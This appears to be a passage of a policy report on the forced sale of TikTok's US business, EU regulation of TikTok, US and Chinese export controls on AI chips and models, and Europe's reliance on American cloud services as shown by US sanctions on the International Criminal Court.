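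TikTok objected that a concern about data could not justify a ban on cooperation over the algorithm. The Supreme Court answered that ByteDance trained the algorithm in China on American users' data and had declined to stop. That is a good answer as far as data is concerned, but the Court did not decide whether the government may force a sale out of fear that a foreign owner would manipulate what people see. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but was glad the Court had not endorsed that fear as a reason, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

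### Five extensions

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025 and returned within hours, after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. The act allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026) lists five extensions made without that certification, on 20 January, 4 April, 19 June, 16 September and 25 September 2025.

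App stores still risked enormous penalties if a later government enforced the law. The Justice Department therefore told Apple in a letter that the company had broken no law by carrying TikTok and that the United States was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objects that this theory lets a president cancel Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they are inconvenient. The objection is hard to dismiss, because Congress had set the deadline and the conditions for extending it in the statute, and the Supreme Court had just upheld the act.

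### The joint venture

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began work on 22 January 2026. Its founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, names three managing investors with 15 per cent each: the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment firm backed by the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder with 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit. Eight other investors, including Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic, share the remaining 35.1 per cent. The seven directors include Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business.

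| Kind of control | Who holds it for US users |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Training data | The venture, which retrains the algorithm on US users' data in Oracle's cloud |
| Source code | ByteDance wrote the original code; the venture reviews it with Oracle's help |
| Daily operation | The venture handles moderation and safety; TikTok's global business handles advertising, e-commerce, marketing and links with the worldwide app |

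Retraining in Oracle's cloud addresses the Supreme Court's concern about data better than it addresses manipulation. Senator Markey (2026), a Democrat who opposed the 2024 act, asked the venture in May whether it would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, and whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would keep supplying updates. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

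Auditing the code is also difficult. TikTok's algorithms contain about two billion lines of code, and Oracle once estimated that a review would take three years, according to a Justice Department declaration that Markey cites. Even after finishing, reviewers might not be able to tell a harmful rule from an ordinary commercial one, since both can be a small change to a weight. Markey describes how ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to choose between installing the update unchecked and leaving users exposed while it reviewed the code.

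The licence is also the deal's main legal weakness. ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake meets the act's first condition, but a continuing licence for the algorithm seems to conflict with the ban on "any cooperation". Supporters can point out that Congress left that judgement to the president, and that a single transfer of code would involve less cooperation than continuing updates. The terms of the licence would help settle this, but Markey was still asking for a copy four months after the deal closed.

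Two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee are challenging the deal in court. Their petition alleges that the venture depends on ByteDance's engineers, legal staff and internal software, and that the venture's data scientists work with colleagues in China on searches of American data and often send them the results. The venture's general counsel told the White House that ByteDance's staff "are prohibited from directly accessing" the protected data. Both statements could be true, because the petition describes American staff passing on results, which is indirect access. The government argues that the petitioners sued too late and have suffered no injury that a court can remedy. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

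The administration has meanwhile treated the security problem as solved. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices if the app's provider is ByteDance or a company "owned" by ByteDance. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), that "owned" means having a controlling stake. This reading is defensible, since few people would say that a minority shareholder owns a company, though Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked it. But the lawyers relied on the general counsel's letter for the facts about security, and they conceded that different facts could undermine their reading. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) ended the ban on government devices on 10 August.

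### How the EU regulated TikTok's conduct

In May 2025 Ireland's DPC, TikTok's lead authority under the GDPR, fined the company €530 million, with €485 million for sending Europeans' data to China and €45 million for not telling users enough about it. In most of the transfers, staff in China remotely accessed data stored on servers elsewhere. TikTok had not shown that the data was protected in China to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. The DPC gave the company six months to comply or stop the transfers, and TikTok appealed.

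The DPC did not need to prove that Chinese officials had ever read the data, and TikTok said they had never asked for it. The case also exposed a weakness in supervision. TikTok told the DPC throughout the investigation that it did not store Europeans' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there. The DPC opened a second investigation that July.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer a feed that does not use personal profiles. They must also assess and reduce risks to elections, children and users' health. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

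| Proceedings opened | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Addictive design and protection of minors | Preliminary finding of a breach through addictive design, February 2026 |
| February 2024 | Advertising transparency | TikTok's commitments became binding, December 2025 |
| February 2024 | Researchers' access to data | Preliminary finding of a breach, October 2025 |
| April 2024 | Rewards for watching videos on TikTok Lite | TikTok withdrew the programme, August 2024 |
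| December 2024 | Foreign interference in Romania's election | Still unresolved in mid-2025 |

The preliminary finding on design comes closest to regulating the algorithm itself. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of the service. TikTok can still contest the finding or offer changes before any decision. The Commission took two years to get this far, which suggests that this method is slow. The TikTok Lite case was much faster, probably because TikTok could give up one new feature more easily than the feed on which its business depends.

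### Evidence of foreign influence

American officials made separate claims about data and manipulation, and the evidence for the data claims is better. In 2024 the Justice Department alleged that TikTok's staff used an internal system called Lark to communicate directly with ByteDance engineers in China (Tucker, 2024). It also said the company could collect information in bulk on users based on their views on subjects such as abortion and gun control. ByteDance had already admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the data of journalists who covered the company. This was a serious abuse of access, but the employees were looking for the journalists' sources, and no public evidence showed that they were working for the Chinese government.

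The US government acknowledged in the appeals court that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States, but argued that ByteDance would try to comply if China asked. The Supreme Court did not rely on the classified evidence, so the public cannot judge whether that evidence was stronger.

In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online influence, looked for signs of manipulation on TikTok by comparing its hashtags with Instagram's. Relative to Instagram, TikTok had far fewer hashtags on subjects that embarrass the Chinese government, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square massacre, than on other political subjects. Critics at the Cato Institute pointed out that Instagram is years older and had more time to collect posts about past events. The two apps also have different users.

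In 2025 the institute's researchers published a better test, which answered some of this criticism. They opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for terms such as "Uyghur" and "Tiananmen". TikTok returned a smaller share of videos critical of the Chinese government than the other platforms did. Popularity does not explain the difference, because TikTok users liked or commented on critical videos almost four times as much as on favourable ones, yet the search results contained nearly three times as many favourable ones. But the researchers did not test the For You page, and they could not tell whether the cause was an instruction, a moderation rule or a flood of videos from pro-government accounts.

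The feed can also favour one political party in ways with no obvious link to China. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 experiments with automated accounts before the 2024 US election. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 12 per cent more recommendations matching their politics than accounts trained on Democratic ones. The researchers could not explain the imbalance, but a system that rewards engagement could produce it without anyone intending to help a party.

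Outsiders may be able to exploit the algorithm without its owner's help, and a change of owner would not prevent the problems seen in Romania and Kenya. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described a TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu involving some 25,000 accounts. Officials suspected Russia, not China. Toma recounts that Mozilla's researchers found more than 130 videos in Kenya with hate speech and inflammatory political content. The videos had over 4 million views, but the researchers found no foreign order behind them.

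The public evidence shows that ByteDance could manipulate the feed, and that TikTok treats some subjects sensitive to China differently than its competitors do. It does not show that the Chinese government ordered this. A government that waits for proof of such an order may never get it, since a small change to a weight in the algorithm leaves little trace. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it also weakens the case for the joint venture, because Oracle's audits could also miss such a change.

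### A new owner or new rules

The United States forced ByteDance to give up most of its American business, whereas the EU regulates the European business but lets ByteDance keep it. In *Beyond the Ban*, Cristiano and Monsees (2025) trace the difference to how each side describes the problem. American policymakers mostly discuss TikTok as a security threat from China, while European policymakers also present it as a matter of public health, child protection and democracy.

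The contrast is only partial. The United States also polices TikTok's conduct, and in August 2026 ByteDance and TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over children's privacy, according to Yicai's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). The European Commission banned the app from its staff's work devices in 2023 on security grounds.

Each approach has a weakness. Under the American approach, a new owner can use the same algorithm for its own purposes. Days after the joint venture took over, American users complained that they could not search for certain subjects and that some videos appeared to have no viewers. The venture blamed a failure at an Oracle data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the app was censoring criticism of Trump. The outage is a plausible explanation, but the 2024 act would not apply even if the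 critics were right, because it covers only apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The EU's rules apply whoever owns TikTok, but they work less well against a company that conceals what it does or does not know where its own data is.

The forced sale fits the platform-led model badly. Congress overrode a company's property rights, and the president then decided when the law would apply. The court petition alleges that the White House told a rival group of bidders that the government, not ByteDance, would choose the buyer. That group had offered $20 billion, while the winning investors paid $14 billion. If this is true, the administration was directing a private sale much as critics of China's state-directed model would expect Beijing to do. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quotes experts who say that the American restrictions depended largely on ownership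 and geopolitics. The Chinese state owns China Daily and had itself used export law to decide what ByteDance could sell.

Chinese and European rules on the design of the algorithm resemble each other more than they resemble the American divestiture law. Both let users switch off personalised recommendations, a choice the divestiture law does not give Americans.

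## Export controls on chips and AI technology

A government that controls part of the AI supply chain has power over other countries as well as companies at home. The most capable models need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a state that can stop a rival from buying them can limit the rival's AI industry and perhaps its armed forces. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, in what Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a "larger geopolitical effort". China has responded with controls on minerals and, in October 2026, a proposal to control exports of its own AI technology.

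### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already have. Banks, for example, joined the payment-messaging service SWIFT because other banks used it. Countries that trade therefore depend on each other less equally than people often assume.

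A state with power over a hub can watch what others do through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut them off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and officials able to use that authority.

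The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, which American companies such as Nvidia design.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Governments with legal power over them |
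|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, and the US through American parts |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US, Japan |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Mainly the US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan, and the US through American tools |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | US |
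| Refined rare earths | Chinese companies | China |

The United States has authority over much of the chip supply chain even though TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does. The rule has a larger extraterritorial reach than the GDPR because it can apply to a sale between two foreign companies.

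### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and for which countries. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse them.

BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

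In *peak FLOPS*, Lockwood calculates the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chip has 528 processing units called tensor cores, each doing 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that makes 989.4 trillion operations a second. The TPP is therefore 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for data in which half the numbers are zeros, but BIS does not count this.

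The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 330% |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% |

The H200 is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026).

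Multiplying by the number of bits makes the measure hard to manipulate. An H100 does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way. BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, which stops companies from avoiding the rule with many small, powerful chips. The H20's performance density, as this second measure is called, is about 2.9. Nvidia kept the chip's TPP just below 2,400, the level at which a chip with that density would have needed a licence.

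TPP does not measure memory speed, however. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer users more than arithmetic speed does. So although the H20 is much worse than the H100 for training models, it can match or beat the H100 at some of the work of running them.

### From the first ban to the H200 sales

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had nearly the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS removed the condition about connection speed, which brought the H800 under control, and Nvidia turned to the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips.

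In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to almost the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule also introduced the first control on model weights, for certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies could export chips freely to 18 allies, while data centres elsewhere faced quotas and security standards. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18, so a data centre in Germany would have had easier access to chips than one in Poland. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

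American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence to export the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with a 25 per cent share for the government.

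BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

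If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could therefore send 500,000 to China. These would have as much computing power, measured by total processing performance (TPP), as 3.3 million H20s.

The applicant must also give BIS a list of the customers in China, Russia and several other countries who will use the chips remotely. This is an example of the panopticon effect, since BIS learns who is using Chinese data centres by requiring this list before the data centres can buy the chips.

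The revenue share is harder to justify than the other conditions. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the administration gets around this by charging a 25 per cent import tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff raises money but does not reduce the risk that a Chinese military laboratory will use the chips. Supporters of the sales argue more convincingly that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will stay dependent on an American company.

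### The rules in December 2026

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on Nvidia chips it could not have imported.

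BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in stages. On 31 May it published guidance that companies need a licence to sell these chips to any business whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), enforcement may have been lacking for 18 months, although administration officials disputed that any loophole had existed.

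A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

That limit equals about 758 H100s. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California and New York classify a model as frontier. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips for research and small models, but not for training a frontier model. It could try to rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. BIS partly anticipated this and counts data centres together if they share work over a network.

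The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

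Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the semiconductor research firm of that name. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could restrict models without that control, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. It had revoked that order by early July, according to the Shenzhen city government's trade digest *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

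### China's answers: minerals, chips and Manus

Chinese companies refine about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, including those in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. Several carmakers in other countries had to stop some production within weeks.

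In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. This exchange of concessions is consistent with the theory, since each side controls something that the other cannot quickly replace.

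The truce has not ended the controls. In June 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The same month, the US Commerce Department put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its own list, as the Shenzhen digest noted.

The Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the chips that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after Trump allowed H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did. By the autumn, officials had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, and had begun to keep foreign AI chips out of data centres that received state money. In January 2026, Reuters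 reported that customs officers were blocking the H200. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies.

This policy gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise prefer Nvidia. Letting in some H200s helps Chinese laboratories keep up while domestic factories expand. Private companies bear much of the burden. DeepSeek, for example, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips.

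Beijing has also prevented Chinese AI companies from leaving with their technology. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

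Manus was by then a Singaporean company selling itself to an American one, so the decision extended Chinese control well beyond China's borders. It was effective because the Chinese government can pressure founders and employees who still have families, property or business in China.

### The draft controls of 16 October 2026

The Manus case depended on investment law, which applies to the sale of a company. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the technology itself. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power, to the export catalogue that has covered recommendation algorithms since 2020.

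| Treatment | AI technologies and activities |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Models trained on China's "core data"; powerful agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that writes and alters malicious code |
| Licence required | Models above certain limits of size or ability; advanced agents; AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Automatic licence | Releasing AI technology as open source; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; having chips made abroad |
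| Not covered | Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already public |

According to Rong, a model needs a licence if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A model that needs a licence only because of its rank could stop needing one when foreign competitors overtake it. An agent needs a licence if, for example, it can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers designs for AI chips with stacked components.

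Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu has not published its weights. Under the draft, Baidu would need a licence to install the model in a foreign bank's data centre, but the bank could use it over the internet without one. The draft would not restrict DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it ranks in the top ten, because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

Open-weight models are among the main reasons that Chinese AI has spread abroad, and the commerce ministry wants this to continue. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that officials would grant automatic licences almost as soon as a company applied. But a company releasing a new model above the limits would still have to apply, which gives officials a chance to stop the release, and they may want that chance. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that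 in July the authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The ministry gave safety as one reason for the draft and said it was not aimed at any country. The ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code fits that explanation. The rule for any model in the world's top ten looks more like protection of a national asset, and so does the draft's timing, shortly after the Manus case. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes the trade expert Wendy Cutler, who warned that the United States might soon retaliate. The new American rule on renting chips came a month later, though BIS had been preparing it for some time.

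Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register any export of a listed technology in advance.

The Chinese draft and the US rule from November differ in what they let foreigners do remotely. The Chinese draft would keep advanced model weights in the country but let foreigners use the models over the internet. The United States no longer has a special export category for weights, and mainly restricts the computing power that Chinese companies could use to train their own models.

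### Whether the American controls have worked

The controls aim to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and so keep their models behind. There is good evidence that China has less computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found that about 75 per cent of their total performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their clusters, so the true difference could be smaller.

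Chinese factories have not made up for the missing imports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the figure to fall to 2 per cent by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved.

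Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and finds that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million.

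If SemiAnalysis is right, China has received several times more restricted chips than Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. Some of the larger sales may have gone through companies that looked legitimate. American policymakers are examining Megaspeed, which, according to press reports, agreed to about $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Johnson writes that some of the chips may have gone to China.

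The evidence on models is less clear. The research group Epoch AI found that, since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones. Rong lists two Chinese models besides ERNIE 5.0 with more than 2 trillion parameters, so a shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building very large models. According to the Reuters report, the controls have nevertheless helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

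It is hard to tell how much the controls contribute to the American lead in AI, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. American companies were already ahead in 2022, and they have more money and a head start in attracting researchers. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Besides affecting the quality of the best model, a chip shortage limits how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run.

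### Self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy from Huawei when they could get better chips from Nvidia. Since then they have had to help Huawei improve its chips and software, and their payments fund its research. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but it did lose revenue in China, and American companies also use such revenue to fund research.

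Supporters of the controls reply that China decided to become self-reliant long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its industrial plan the following year. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again in 2025, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that selling more Nvidia chips would not change this policy.

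The reply is convincing about the government's aims but less so about private companies, which did not share those aims until they lost access to Nvidia chips. The controls may also have contributed to the government's distrust of the H20. After three years of changing American rules, Chinese officials had good reason to think that Washington could withdraw the chip again. Farrell and Newman warned more generally that when a state uses a chokepoint, it gives everyone else a reason to build a way around it.

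The value of the controls to the United States therefore depends largely on how soon AI's most important effects come. If the next three or four years are decisive, a shortage of chips then could matter more than a stronger Huawei in 2035. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States may have exchanged a lasting commercial advantage for a temporary lead. The American reversals make both outcomes worse, because China has received enough chips to reduce the shortage but has never had a supply reliable enough to make its companies give up on Huawei.

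### The Dutch chokepoint

A lack of machines has slowed China's progress in making chips more than a lack of chip designs. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China. It withheld the licence in 2019 under pressure from the first Trump administration, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, makes AI chips with older ASML machines by printing some layers several times, which is slower and produces more defects. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028.

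ASML gives Europe a chokepoint of its own, which the United States also depends on because Intel's and TSMC's factories in Arizona need its machines. But under the EU's rules on goods with military uses, national governments decide on export licences, so the Dutch government rather than the European Commission decides on ASML's.

The Dutch government is not entirely free to decide what ASML exports either. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, which gives US officials a legal way to stop the machines from being exported from the Netherlands. American legislators want to use such powers more often. In April 2026, according to the Shenzhen digest, a House committee passed the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. ASML would lose a lot of business, since China accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024.

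On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's simple, cheap chips. Within weeks, carmakers across Europe began to run short of chips, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended the order.

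## Europe's dependence on American cloud services and models

The Netherlands can withhold the machines that make advanced chips, but European governments and companies rent most of their cloud computing and get most of their advanced AI models from American firms. The US government can therefore interrupt services in Europe by giving orders to American companies. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, has experienced this most directly. The disruption there began with email, but many Europeans use AI through the same companies' clouds, under the same American laws.

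### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump responded in February 2025 with Executive Order 14203, which allows sanctions on the court's staff, and his administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Court employees said Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and banks in Britain blocked his accounts, according to the Associated Press's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025).

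That May, Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court (ICC), but acknowledged the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, telling British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access. An MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and that Khan lost his account as a result. Milward replied "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the ICC and asked to correct the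 record, but maintained that the court decides which users have access (Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

The two sides' statements conflict less than they seem to, because the court's employees were describing one man's email account and Microsoft's denials concern its services to the court as a whole. Both sides agree that Khan lost his email because of the sanctions, but it is still unclear who switched it off. If the court's staff did, they were presumably responding to a law that forbade Microsoft to serve him, so who did it matters more for Microsoft's reputation than for the court's independence.

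Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon when the United States sanctioned him in August 2025, according to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026).

The International Criminal Court began to prepare for more American sanctions. By September 2026 it had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German package of open-source office programs, and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. It also paid staff months in advance, as Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times.

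### Sanctions on the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury added the ICC itself to its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate". The Treasury also issued four general licences exempting certain transactions. One allows activities necessary to keep the court running for 180 days, and the others cover information technology, pensions and detainees. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department described the 180 days as time for the court's member states to make progress on American concerns. The administration was thus using the threat of a cut-off to bargain with them.

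News reports differ on how much technology the International Criminal Court will lose under American sanctions. Quell (2026) writes in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies, which have six months to end their business with it. But according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Dutch newspaper found that the technology licence lets American companies continue to supply, develop and maintain business software for the court, with no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Xinhua also lists a technology exemption, so the six-month limit probably does not apply to much of the court's software.

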